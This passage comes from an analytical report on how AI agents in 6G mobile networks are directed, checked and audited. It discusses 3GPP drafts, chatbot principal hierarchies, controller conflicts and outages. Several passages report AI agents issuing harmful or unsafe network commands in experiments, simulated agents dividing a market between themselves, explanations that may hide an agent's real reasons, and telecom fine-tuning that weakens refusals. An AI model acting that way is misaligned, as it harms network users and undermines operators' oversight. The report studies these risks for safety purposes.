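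Whose instructions apply to personal data is less clear. Stephan, Schott and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent protocols for 6G systems*, wanted agent protocols to include a way to collect the user's consent before agents exchange sensitive personal data. The February requirement for exchanging personal data with the communication assistant mentions only regulation and the operator's policy. However, the same draft's definition of the assistant allows it to use stored user data only with the subscriber's permission, so the omission of consent may be less serious than it looks.

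### Agents that belong to someone else

Ten of the February requirements concern agents from outside companies. These agents could register with the network, request services, find one another, form groups and divide up roles for a shared task. The network would check an agent's identity and link it to a subscriber, permanently or for one task. The operator would then know whose account an agent was using, but not necessarily whose interests it was serving.

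IETF's *AI Agent Use Cases and Requirements in 6G* (2026) describes a man called Harry who is away on business and needs his robot to walk his dog. He sends the request to the network's own AI agent through his operator's portal. Suppose that during the walk the robot asks the network for a faster video link. Harry pays for the subscription, but the robot's maker wrote the software that made the request. The maker may want the video to watch for traffic, which Harry would approve of, or to train its next model, which he might not, and the operator would see the same request in either case.

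A January draft, 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on Table 14.1.8-2 Network AI Agent* (2026), would have helped a little. It included a requirement to link the source of an intent to both a subscriber and the resulting actions. The February text keeps only the link to a subscription. If Harry later complained about his bill, his operator could tell that Ron had sent a request, but the February requirement wouldn't oblige the operator to keep track of what the network did in response.

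The January draft on outside agents also included a requirement to let users write policies for what their own agents could do unprompted, at least for agents running on computers in the operator's network. A user might, for example, allow an agent to share her location with one family member, or to call the emergency services if it detected a serious danger. This would have given users more control than a yes-or-no choice. The requirement doesn't appear in the February AI tables. 3GPP may have moved it to another part of the report, or the companies may not have agreed on it.

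An agent can also pass a task on. In the designs that Shuang and Menghan describe, a 6G network that can't fulfil a request itself may call on an outside company's agent. That agent then acts for the network, which acts for the subscriber, and her original limits protect her only if the network passes them on.

### Two operators, two policies

The phrase "operator's policy" works well when only one operator is involved. When the passenger crosses the border, there are two operators, and the February conditions don't distinguish between them.

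Both operators have a reasonable claim. Her home operator sold her the service, and perhaps charged extra for good video. The visited operator has to share limited airtime among its own customers and those of other operators. In 5G, the roaming agreement settles much of this in advance, in terms that both networks' software can apply directly. Intents are harder to settle in advance because they need interpretation. The home operator's agent might follow its operator's policy and take "steady" to mean 10 megabits per second, while the visited operator's agent follows its own operator's policy and takes it to mean 3.

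3GPP still has to choose between the two networks for intents, and roaming requests without an intent have had even less attention. According to Kheirkhah's mapping, only Tejas Networks and Huawei had proposed ways to handle such requests as of April 2026.

Roaming also involves the laws of two states. The visited network must obey the law of the country where it operates, while the home operator remains subject to the law at home on matters such as the subscriber's personal data. The term "regulatory requirements" covers both, but there is no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

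In one use case in 3GPP's January draft, an operator's network fails in a disaster and a rival takes in its subscribers. AI agents could negotiate how many people to accept and for how long, within an agreement that the operators would make outside 3GPP. Each agent would presumably represent its own operator. No one in the negotiation would directly represent the subscribers who had lost service, even though they would have more at stake than either company.

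### How chatbot rules rank principals

The published rules for general AI models deal with conflicting instructions much more explicitly. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a list of principals much like the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, with Anthropic first, then "operators", then users. (An operator here is any business that builds on Claude, and needn't have anything to do with telecoms.)

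Anthropic doesn't treat its list of principals as a strict hierarchy. A business can narrow what Claude does for users, but it can't turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. The constitution also covers people who are affected but aren't principals. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

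Under these rules, OpenAI and Anthropic each put themselves at the top, partly because they train the model and are responsible for how it behaves everywhere. 3GPP's draft conditions give the model's developer no role, and the telecom operator's policy governs nearly everything. Both arrangements could apply to the same software. Stephan and colleagues suggest that agents in 6G networks could use large language models to interpret complex requests, and an operator may well buy such a model instead of training one. 3GPP's conditions would then put the operator in charge, while the developer's rules would treat it as a business customer ranking below the developer.

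Most instructions would satisfy both sets of rules. But if an operator told an agent built on Claude to mislead subscribers about a fault in a way that damaged their interests, Claude should refuse under Anthropic's rules. Subscribers might be glad of that, but an operator might reasonably worry about what else a supplier's rules could stop its network from doing, particularly because the supplier can change them.

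3GPP could fairly easily borrow from these documents an explicit order of priority for resolving conflicts and a short list of protections that no business customer can remove. Both would suit agents that take requests from people. They are less useful for the AI that does most of the work in a network, because it doesn't receive requests from anyone in particular.

### When nobody has made a request

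A ranking of principals determines whose message an AI follows when messages conflict. A controller in a base station receives measurements, such as signal strengths and queue lengths, and a formula for scoring the results, so it has no conflicting messages to rank. Whoever wrote the formula has already decided how to resolve conflicts between subscribers and the operator.

Other assumptions behind the rules for chatbots also fail here. A chatbot can ask a user what she meant or explain why it won't do something. Under the February draft, a network could similarly discuss with a user whether her intent is feasible and negotiate over the service. But a subscriber who sent no intent gets no such conversation, and usually doesn't know that a decision was made. The rules for chatbots also tend to assume that helping one user doesn't leave others worse off, whereas phones in a cell compete for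 the same airtime.

Energy saving is a good example, because 3GPP's draft requirement for it depends on the operator's policy alone. Base stations transmit on carriers, which are separate blocks of radio spectrum, and can save electricity by putting one to sleep when traffic is light. Suppose that doing so would cut the throughput of each phone in the cell from 60 to 35 Mbit/s. An AI controller gives each option the score

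w × saving + (1 − w) × quality,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of saving energy. If the carrier sleeps, saving is 1 and quality is 35/60, or about 0.58. If it stays awake, saving is 0 and quality is 1.

| w | Score if asleep | Score if awake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Carrier stays awake |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Carrier sleeps |

Sleep scores higher when w + (1 − w) × 35/60 is greater than 1 − w, that is, when w exceeds 5/17, or about 0.29. Whoever sets w at 0.2 or 0.4 therefore makes the decision for everyone in the cell. The AI follows its instructions correctly in both cases, so testing whether it follows them would not show whether w was fair.

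How the engineer scores energy and quality matters too, not just the choice of w. If an engineer scores the energy saving at 0.5 because other sites could save twice as much, the carrier sleeps only when w exceeds about 0.45. Or suppose the cell has ten users, nine of whom need no more than 10 Mbit/s, while the tenth needs 50. If the engineer measures quality as the share of users who get what they need, it falls only from 1 to 0.9 when the carrier sleeps, so the carrier sleeps whenever w exceeds about 0.09. On that measure it would sleep at either value in the table, and the tenth user would bear the whole loss.

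A regulator can intervene without choosing any of these numbers. A minimum of 40 Mbit/s would keep the carrier awake whatever the value of w. Subscriber permission is much harder to apply. The carrier is either asleep or awake for the whole cell, so if each subscriber had a veto, a single refusal would keep it awake for everyone. (What happens when another automatic controller is trying to improve quality at the same time is a separate problem.)

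### Could the AI ask everyone?

If individual permission can't settle whose instructions the AI should follow, the AI might combine the preferences of everyone it affects. Economists and AI researchers have long studied how to combine preferences, and some of their results are less discouraging for network AI than they sound.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold: each person's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, the group's preferences obey them too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. This supports using a weighted sum, as the controller's formula does, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. It gives no reason to count a premium subscriber twice or a roaming visitor as half.

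Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions: the group prefers A to B if everyone does, its choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking always prevails. An AI may still be able to serve many people fairly, although the theorem is sometimes taken to rule this out. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as whether the carrier is asleep or awake, where a majority vote meets the conditions. It also assumes that people might rank the options in any order. If running the carrier at half power were a third option, most people would probably rank the three along a line from more service to more saving, and majority voting works for preferences like that. Finally,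 the theorem uses only rankings, while an operator can measure how many megabits each person would lose.

Misreporting is a more practical worry. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every voting rule that doesn't rely on chance either always follows one person's preference or sometimes rewards someone for lying about their own. Their result applies when three or more outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order.

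This can happen when the operator sets w to the average of what subscribers want. Suppose five subscribers want 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60. The average is 0.31, and the carrier sleeps. The subscriber who wanted 0.25 could have claimed to want 0, which would have lowered the average to 0.26 and kept the carrier awake. If the operator uses the median instead, w is 0.25 and lying doesn't help anyone, as long as each person prefers values closer to their own favourite. For example, if the subscriber who wants 0.60 claims to want 1, the median is still 0.25. However, the median ignores how much each person stands to lose.

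In a network, software would do most of the exaggerating. Any app can attach an urgent intent to its traffic if doing so is free. Charging for priority discourages this but favours people with money. Operators can also detect exaggeration by comparing the bandwidth an app requests with what it uses, such as 20 Mbit/s requested and 3 used.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models an AI that learns what several people want by watching them choose, then acts to maximise their total benefit. People have some incentive to mislead it, but a misleading choice gives them a worse result in the meantime, which weakens the incentive. A busy network has a similar deterrent if an app must give up later priority to claim it now.

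None of these theorems supports letting the operator decide alone, so any argument for doing so has to rest on other grounds. A rule that always follows one party's preference gives no one a reason to lie, but only because it ignores what everyone else reports.

### Should the operator be the only principal?

There are good reasons for the AI to follow a single principal. People can then check its behaviour against one set of instructions and know which company to blame. Similarly, a bus driver follows the company's timetable rather than each passenger's wishes. Passengers mostly prefer this, and they rely on the ticket, consumer law and safety rules for protection. An AI that weighed strangers' claims for itself would be making political decisions that nobody had authorised it to make, probably in a way that was hard to inspect.

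The industry's designs already lean toward operator control. Shuang and Menghan describe the core design with new agent functions as "operator-controlled" and the separate AI domain as "operator-managed". An operator can hardly promise reliable service if it can't direct the AI in its own network.

This answer depends on contracts and the law covering the people affected, which they don't always do. The roaming passenger has no contract with the company whose AI is sharing out the airtime, and an employee or child may have no contract with any operator. Consumer contracts seldom promise a particular speed at a given time, so someone who loses 25 Mbit/s for an evening may have nothing to enforce. She probably won't complain either, because to her a sleeping carrier looks just like poor coverage. Contracts and lawsuits are worst at handling losses that are small, scattered and invisible. Providers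 and deployers of AI have some legal duties that don't depend on a contract, but how far those duties cover network AI is a separate question.

So there is a case for giving affected people some standing of their own. LaCroix's broad use of "principals", which includes the people a system affects, suggests this too. They could have standing without giving the AI orders. For example, the operator could have to publish how it sets w, a consumer body or regulator could have the right to challenge the setting, or some level of service could be off limits to any trade-off. Emergency calls are the obvious candidate for a fixed minimum, since no plausible energy saving would justify losing one.

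Standing also has drawbacks. Consultation is slow, and an operator may have thousands of cells with different traffic. The groups that turn up to a consultation may not resemble the people in the cell. Publishing the settings could also help app makers game the system. These are decent reasons to consult people on general objectives rather than individual decisions, and to let the operator run the network.

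It seems reasonable to answer differently for different kinds of AI. An agent carrying out a subscriber's own request should treat her as a principal within the operator's limits. If someone else is using the phone, that person should have at least some protections that the subscriber can't sign away. A controller that shares out airtime or puts carriers to sleep should take instructions only from the operator, provided that someone outside the company can set minimums and question the weights. The roaming passenger would still be hard to protect, because the visited country's regulator has little reason to ask what foreign visitors want, and her own regulator has no power over the masts across the border.

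## What can go wrong when every part works as designed?

The energy-saving controller in the earlier example was the only one adjusting its cell. On a real network, several controllers may adjust the same cell, each with a different goal and perhaps from a different vendor. Each can meet its specification while the network as a whole does something nobody wanted.

### Two cells, two rules

Suppose two cells of equal capacity cover the same area. An energy-saving rule puts one of them to sleep when both are below 30% load. A service-quality rule from another vendor wakes it when the other cell's load exceeds 50%. One evening, the combined traffic is 55% of what a single cell can carry.

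1. The traffic splits evenly, so each cell is at 27.5%. Both are below 30%, and the energy rule puts one to sleep.
2. The remaining cell now carries everything and is at 55%. This is above 50%, so the quality rule wakes the other cell.
3. The traffic splits evenly again, and the energy rule puts a cell back to sleep.

This continues as long as traffic stays at that level. If each rule waits five minutes before acting, the cell changes state 12 times an hour, and each change moves half the traffic from one cell to another. Some calls may drop during these moves, and the cell uses energy each time it starts up, so both goals suffer.

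Testing either rule alone would show nothing wrong. Let L be the combined load as a percentage of one cell's capacity. The energy rule acts when L/2 is below 30, that is, when L is below 60. The quality rule acts when L is above 50. Any load between 50 and 60 therefore keeps the cell switching on and off. More generally, with a sleep threshold s and a wake threshold w, the rules cycle when w < L < 2s, which can't happen if w is at least 2s. Raising the wake threshold to 60% would solve the problem, and so would lowering the sleep threshold to 25%. (The even split matters too. If the loads were 35% and 20%, the busier cell would keep both awake.)

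Real networks use similar pairs of thresholds. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) describes a 4G and 5G feature in which one cell stays on for coverage and another adds capacity. The capacity cell sleeps when its own load falls below one threshold and wakes when the coverage cell's load rises above another.

An engineer can check thresholds like these on paper but has to run tests on a trained controller, as with the trained scheduler described earlier. Theory doesn't yet help much because, according to *Cascade Network Stability of Synchronized Traffic Load Balancing* (2024), studies of whether load balancing settles down usually assume a small network in which every cell follows the same policy.

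### Conflicts between radio applications

Most measurements of controller conflict come from Open RAN, a way of building radio access networks from different vendors' parts, connected by standard interfaces. An Open RAN network's controller runs separate applications. Some, called xApps, adjust the radio network on timescales from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while others, called rApps, work over longer periods.

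The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind the specifications, recognises three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters, and engineers can observe that these affect each other or the same measurement. An implicit conflict is similar, except that engineers can't observe the link.

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, ran an xApp that maximises throughput and an xApp that saves energy on a real testbed. Alone, the throughput xApp delivered about 4 Mbit/s, and the energy xApp used only about 5 of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity. When both ran together, the allocation of blocks swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the throughput xApp delivered alone, yet the network used more capacity than with the energy xApp alone. Even applications with similar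 goals could reduce users' throughput by 16%.

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) connected five ordinary phones to a cell divided into three slices, which are shares of capacity for different services. One xApp set the size of each slice, up to 39% of the cell. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each slice. In 17 minutes, their detector logged 147 guarantees larger than the slice, 49 cases where the guarantees exceeded the whole cell, and 11 cases of a slice size changing repeatedly.

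The figures of 147 and 49 are weak evidence of how often conflicts would occur in practice, because a 40% guarantee never fits in a 39% slice and three such guarantees always add up to 120%. The 11 oscillations are more interesting because only one xApp could change the slice sizes. A single controller reacting to uneven traffic seems to have caused them, with no other controller working against it. During one busy stretch, slices also used more than their configured maximum in 39% of readings, so an operator would have been wrong to treat the limits as a safeguard.

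Operators can look for conflicts before they install an application. One tool for this, PACIFISTA, profiles each application in a test environment, estimates how badly any two would clash, and lets the operator reject pairs above a chosen severity. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes that PACIFISTA doesn't settle individual clashes once the applications are running. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) adds that preventive tools can't verify that the performance loss on the live network is tolerable.

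Other methods intervene while the network is running. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, studied an xApp that raises a base station's power to improve coverage and another that lowers it to save energy. Their method predicts the weakest phone's signal after both changes, then allows for a margin based on past prediction errors, 3.36 dB in their example. With a minimum acceptable signal of −95 dBm (less negative is stronger), the method lets both changes through if the prediction is −91.64 dBm or better. If the prediction is below −98.36 dBm, it blocks or shrinks the power cut. Between those values, it holds back the power cut and waits for a new measurement, up to a time limit.

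In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. The safety margin depends on future errors resembling past ones, so it is least reliable in the unusual conditions where an operator would most need it.

The O-RAN Alliance has also been studying the problem. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) lists several of the alliance's technical reports on conflict mitigation, including one from June 2025.

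### A safeguard that disconnected a network

Automatic systems can combine badly even without AI. On 22 February 2024, AT&T Mobility, one of the largest US operators, lost its network nationwide for at least 12 hours. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, reported that July that the outage cut off more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls, including more than 25,000 calls to the emergency number 911.

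The regulator traced the outage to a network expansion during overnight maintenance. AT&T staff installed misconfigured equipment without the peer review that company procedures required. In response, the network entered "protect mode", an automatic safeguard meant to stop a fault from affecting other services, and disconnected every device. AT&T reversed the change in about two hours. By then, millions of phones were trying to register again, as they are designed to after losing a connection, and they overwhelmed the registration systems for most of the day.

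AI does not appear in the regulator's account. But apart from the original error, much of the damage came from automatic responses that were each sensible on their own. An AI controller reacting to the same fault would have added another automatic response for engineers to anticipate.

### Targets that leave people out

A controller can also do harm while meeting its target, because the target omits something. Suppose an AI adjusts the tilt of an antenna to maximise average download speed, which it calculates from reports that phones send. In one cell, 95 phones get 20 Mbit/s and five in a valley get 1 Mbit/s, for an average of 19.05. If the AI tilts the antenna down a little, the five lose their signal. Phones without a signal don't send reports, so the average rises to 20 and the operator's dashboard shows an improvement.

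This can happen without dishonesty or malfunction. Adding the number of connected phones to the target would help in the valley, but the target may still omit something else. A metric for a whole region can hide poor service in one village, and a daily average can hide poor service during the hour when everyone leaves a stadium.

In simulations, energy-saving controllers closely follow whatever target they are given. *QoS-Aware Energy Optimization via Cell Switching in Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) compared controllers that put small base stations to sleep and move their users to a large one. The proposed controller, which had a service-quality requirement, cut power consumption by about 30% in light traffic and 15% in heavy traffic. A version without that requirement kept switching off as many small stations as the large one had room for, regardless of the effect on users' service. *Propagation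 and Rate-Aware Cell Switching Optimization in HAPS-Assisted Wireless Networks* (2026) found a similar effect from changing only the weights, as in the earlier carrier example. Only weights that favoured saving power reduced consumption at every number of users.

A target can also be based on the right quantity but a poor summary of it. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated two AI agents negotiating over shared radio bandwidth and computing power. One agent represented ordinary broadband, with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, and the other represented a service for uses such as remote machinery, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. In one version, both agents judged a deal by its average delay, while in the other they used the delay in the very worst cases and kept a safety margin.

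| | Judging by average delay | Judging by worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Typical energy saving | 26–30% | 2–15% |
| Breaches of the 10 ms limit in 200 negotiations | 11 | 0 |

An operator that looked only at energy use and average delay would choose the agents that broke the limit. The researchers wrote the averaging rule into the agents, so the experiment measures the effect of a bad target, not whether language models tend to choose one. The cautious agents also kept spare capacity, which accounts for some of their advantage. The averaging agents reportedly stayed within 7.4 milliseconds for 99.999% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 11 breaches of a 10-millisecond limit. The comparison between the agents is probably sound, but the reported breach rate may be unreliable.

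All of this evidence comes from simulations. A case on a live network would be hard to spot because the operator's own figures would look good.

### When many operators depend on one supplier

Suppose a country has three mobile operators, and each one's AI has a 1% chance per year of failing badly in some unusual situation. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three use the same model and the same situation makes every copy fail, the chance is one in a hundred. In many countries a phone can place an emergency call over any operator's network, so a shared failure also removes that backup.

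Telecom operators have already had a shared failure without AI. In December 2018, O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan lost mobile data service on the same day. Both used core network software from Ericsson, and the company attributed the failures mainly to an expired certificate, a digital credential with an end date, in two versions of that software. The two operators were on opposite sides of the world and shared no cables, customers or regulator. (Grid engineers met the same problem with solar equipment programmed to disconnect at a single frequency.)

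The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 involved machine learning only indirectly. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. According to the company, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file listing the inputs for a machine-learning model that detects automated visitors. Cloudflare sends this file to all its servers every few minutes. The software that loads it had a fixed limit on the number of inputs and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Otherwise unrelated websites went down together because they all relied on Cloudflare, and most traffic took about three hours to recover.

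The model didn't make a wrong decision, but it needed fresh data on every server at once, so an ordinary database error spread quickly to all of them. AI in mobile networks will often need data updated in the same way, and a vendor that sends a retrained model to all its customers on the same night could spread a fault similarly.

AI may also make dependence harder to see. An operator might buy from two vendors to avoid relying on only one, without knowing that both built their agents on the same language model. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI systems in networks fail together because they share a model.

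Research on agents that influence each other comes closest to describing this problem. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents score a cell from 0 to 100. The first can measure only signalling traffic and dropped handovers, but it also claims that user traffic is heavy, at 70. The second can measure user traffic, and its own data would give a score near 35, but it reports 52 after reading the first agent's claim. A check on the first agent catches the unsupported claim, but the second agent passes its check because it can measure user traffic.

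They prove a general version of this. If each agent's error is its divergence from what its own data would support, then

joint divergence = sum of individual divergences + total correlation,

where total correlation measures how much the agents' messages depend on one another. It is zero only if the messages are independent. Checking agents separately therefore tends to make them look more reliable than they are, and better individual checks don't close the gap. In their tests, separate checks missed up to 23% of the joint divergence. The dependence in that work comes from shared measurements and conversation, but agents built on one model would presumably have more of it.

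### Language models doing network tasks

The controllers discussed so far mostly follow formulas. Agents built on large language models also read reports, write commands and negotiate, and they have some faults of their own.

AI agents often fail at network repairs, and some of their attempts make matters worse. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, gave ten openly available models a small emulated network with one or two faults and up to ten commands to fix it. Across 4,500 attempts, the best model repaired the network 77% of the time and the worst 18%. Excluding scenarios in which the faults had broken nothing, the figures are 73% and 7%. Weaker models issued harmful commands more often.

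A list of forbidden commands wouldn't prevent this, because the same command can repair the network in one state and damage it in another. The researchers, from Nokia Bell Labs and German research institutes, instead used signals from inside the model to predict harm or progress. At the same rate of false alarms, this method missed 28–38% fewer cases than a check based on the command, the visible state of the network and the model's confidence. It requires access to the model's internals, which an operator may not have if it rents the model from another company.

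An agent can also reach a correct answer and then act on it too late. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WirelessOpsAgent* with 600 episodes where measurements could be out of date, unavailable, contradictory or in the wrong units. The agent had to decide whether to act, wait, request the data again or ask a person. They compared models working alone with models behind a layer of checks that traced each number to its source, repaired what it could and blocked unsupported actions.

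| Model | Unsafe actions, working alone | Unsafe actions, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7% | 10.3% |

These aren't rates to expect on a real network, because the researchers designed two-thirds of the episodes so that acting was wrong, and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026. They also disclose a scoring error that counted 39 correct actions by the checked version of GPT-5.4-mini as unsafe. Excluding the affected category, that version took 8 unsafe actions in 480 episodes, or under 2%. When they removed the final rule that decides whether an action may go ahead, the unsafe rate rose to 69%, so most of the protection came from the checks around the model rather than from the model itself.

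Negotiating agents can waste capacity in a less visible way. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) found that agents stayed close to their opening proposals and reserved more capacity than they needed. People also stay close to opening figures, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Drawing the opening proposals partly at random, usually a little below the calculated need, raised energy savings to as much as 25% over 200 simulated negotiations. Delays stayed within their limits with and without this change, so an operator checking only for breaches would not have noticed the waste. The experiment used a very small model, with one billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

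The last of these faults appears before an agent starts work. Companies often fine-tune a general model, or train it further on their own material, to teach it telecom standards. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested whether this weakens a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. They wrote 125 harmful requests about networks, on topics such as bypassing authentication, and counted how often models complied. The top three rows of the table show models they fine-tuned on telecom questions and answers. The bottom two show public models that other researchers trained on large collections of telecom documents.

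| Model | Before telecom training | After | After a safety repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.3% | 28.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 22.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 26.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Tele-it | 6.5% | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-2B-Tele-it | 5.5% | 50.0% | 8.7% |

Training Llama-2 on harmless telecom material raised its accuracy on telecom questions from 29.0% to 38.7%, as intended. But a dataset of only 80 questions was enough to raise its share of harmful answers to 14%. One likely reason is that a model's refusals depend heavily on the first few words of its reply, and training on tables, lists and formulas changes those words.

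The repair merges the most affected parts of the model with the corresponding parts of a version trained on safe answers. It lowered Llama-2's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mixing safe refusals into the telecom training worked nearly as well and is simpler.

The tested models are small and older, an AI classifier scored their answers to questions, and the test didn't cover actions on a network. Still, an operator could accidentally weaken a developer's built-in protections while teaching the model about base stations.

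### Are these just engineering faults?

A sceptic could say that none of this is new, because networks have always had conflicting settings, misleading metrics and shared suppliers. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) calls misconfiguration a major cause of internet outages, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reports that network failures often have simple causes, such as faulty components and the side effects of other changes. Engineers have established ways to deal with these problems: peer review, laboratory tests, introducing a change at a few sites first, and being able to reverse it. AT&T's outage followed a failure to use these methods, so it doesn't show that they are ineffective.

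People who want AI agents in networks often also want their changes checked before they take effect. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes that a language model collect evidence and suggest small changes, while separate tools verify every change before it takes effect. In *6G Needs Agents*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) argue for agents throughout 6G, but would still validate each action before conventional network software carries it out. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of 480 configuration tasks, observes that few operators would let a language-model agent configure a live network directly.

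The sceptic is mostly right about conflicts between controllers, which engineers can handle with enough effort and discipline. They can space out thresholds, let only one application set each parameter, and test applications together. Trained controllers make this more laborious because, as with channel compression, engineers who retrain one must repeat its tests with all the others.

Existing practice also helps a lot with language-model agents. Ordinary software checks produced most of the improvement in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and fairly simple methods restored most of the refusals in Djuhera and colleagues'. But an agent can still respond differently to the same situation on another day, so passing a test is weaker evidence for an agent than for conventional software.

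The reply is weaker when operators share a supplier. Engineers know to avoid a single point of failure, but each operator tests only its own network, so it can't learn from those tests that its rivals depend on the same model. Someone would have to look across the whole market to find that out.

Reliability practice doesn't solve the problem of badly chosen targets, because it tests only whether a system achieves its target. The controller that cut off five phones in a valley would pass every such test, and introducing it at a few sites first would only produce more good figures. Someone has to ask who is missing from the measurements, which is closer to the alignment problem than to conventional fault-finding.

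Much public worry about AI concerns a different possibility, that an AI will pursue goals of its own. Published research on telecom control doesn't appear to include any experiment in which an agent did this, and neither the AT&T nor the Cloudflare outage was an example. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents, playing competing firms in a simulated market, divided the market between them without being told to. This suggests that agents from rival vendors might cooperate in ways an operator didn't intend. But firms in such a game are supposed to make profits, and dividing the market is a way to do that, so the result isn't evidence of independent goals. The network experiments described here measured repairs, unsafe actions, delays and energy use. None of them looked for hidden goals, so the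 fact that they reported none is only weak reassurance.

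## Who checks how the AI behaves, and what does the law require?

Telecom equipment already goes through several kinds of check, from laboratory tests before sale to official reports after a failure. Engineers designed most of these checks to find equipment that breaks, lets intruders in or can't work with other equipment. AI with a badly chosen target may have none of these faults, so the checks could miss it.

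Suppose a vendor retrains the model that schedules airtime in a base station and sends operators the new version. Every message still follows the 3GPP format, but the model has learned to raise total traffic by giving less airtime to phones at the edge of the cell. Their speed falls from 5 Mbit/s to 0.5 Mbit/s.

### What the existing checks would notice

| Check | Who runs it | What it observes |
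|---|---|---|
| Conformance testing | Laboratories, using 3GPP's test specifications | Whether phones and base station radios send valid messages and signals |
| Security assurance | Auditors and laboratories in a GSMA scheme, using 3GPP's security specifications | How a vendor develops its software, and whether the product resists known kinds of attack |
| Open radio network testing | Test centres approved by the O-RAN Alliance | Whether parts from different vendors follow the interfaces and work together |
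| Acceptance testing | The operator | Whether equipment performs as the contract promises, in a laboratory and at trial sites |
| Outage reporting | The national regulator | Losses of service above a certain size |

Conformance tests wouldn't catch the new scheduler keeping a phone waiting. In a typical test, a laboratory connects a phone to equipment that imitates a network, sends it standard messages and compares its replies with the specification. For a base station, the laboratory measures radio properties such as transmitted power. A scheduler that keeps a phone waiting still sends valid messages, and 3GPP doesn't specify the model that decides who waits. 3GPP can set a minimum accuracy for some AI features, such as predicting the best beam in simulated radio conditions, which is closer to a test of behaviour. But a model that does well in a simulation can still do badly on a real street,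 and the result applies only to the version the laboratory tested.

3GPP's security specifications list tests for each type of equipment, such as tests of whether a base station encrypts traffic properly and rejects tampered software. Under the GSMA's scheme, auditors also examine how the vendor controls versions and fixes weaknesses. These checks might well stop an intruder from replacing the scheduler's model, but they wouldn't stop the vendor's own engineers from installing a worse one if they signed and documented the update correctly.

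The O-RAN Alliance's test centres award certificates to single products and badges to combinations that work together. Some of their tests measure speed and delay with real phones connected, so a test that happened to put a phone at the edge of the cell could expose the neglect. The centres are also well suited to looking for clashes between controllers. However, a badge covers only particular versions in a particular arrangement. If a network has four controllers from four vendors and each vendor sends an update every month, the combination changes up to 48 times a year.

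The operator has the best chance of noticing that speeds have fallen at the edge of the cell. It can install the update at a few sites and compare them with similar sites that still run the old version. If it records speeds at the edge, it will probably see the fall within a day or two and refuse the update. If it records only total traffic, the update will look like an improvement. The operator can also repeat its tests after every update, which no outside checker does routinely, but it has little commercial reason to look for harm to people who aren't its customers.

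Regulators hear about failures only afterwards, and only about large ones. US rules, for example, require a report when an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. If 200 people at the edges of cells lose usable service for four hours, the total is 48,000 user-minutes. The operator probably wouldn't call this an outage anyway, because every cell is still working.

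### What a behavioural audit would need

A behavioural audit would examine how the AI treats people in many situations, and whether that treatment is what the operator, the regulator or the subscriber asked for. An auditor would need several things that existing checks mostly don't provide.

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, which the operators' alliance NGMN published on 11 August 2026, calls for agents to produce detailed logs so that engineers can later examine an action and understand the reasons for it. This is easy for an agent that changes a few settings an hour. But a scheduler that makes a decision every millisecond makes 86.4 million a day in each cell, so an auditor would have to work from a sample of decisions and daily summaries for different groups of phones.

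An agent's reasons are harder to record than its actions, because its written explanation may leave out what determined its choice. The auditor would do better to test the explanation by checking what the agent does when the stated reason no longer applies.

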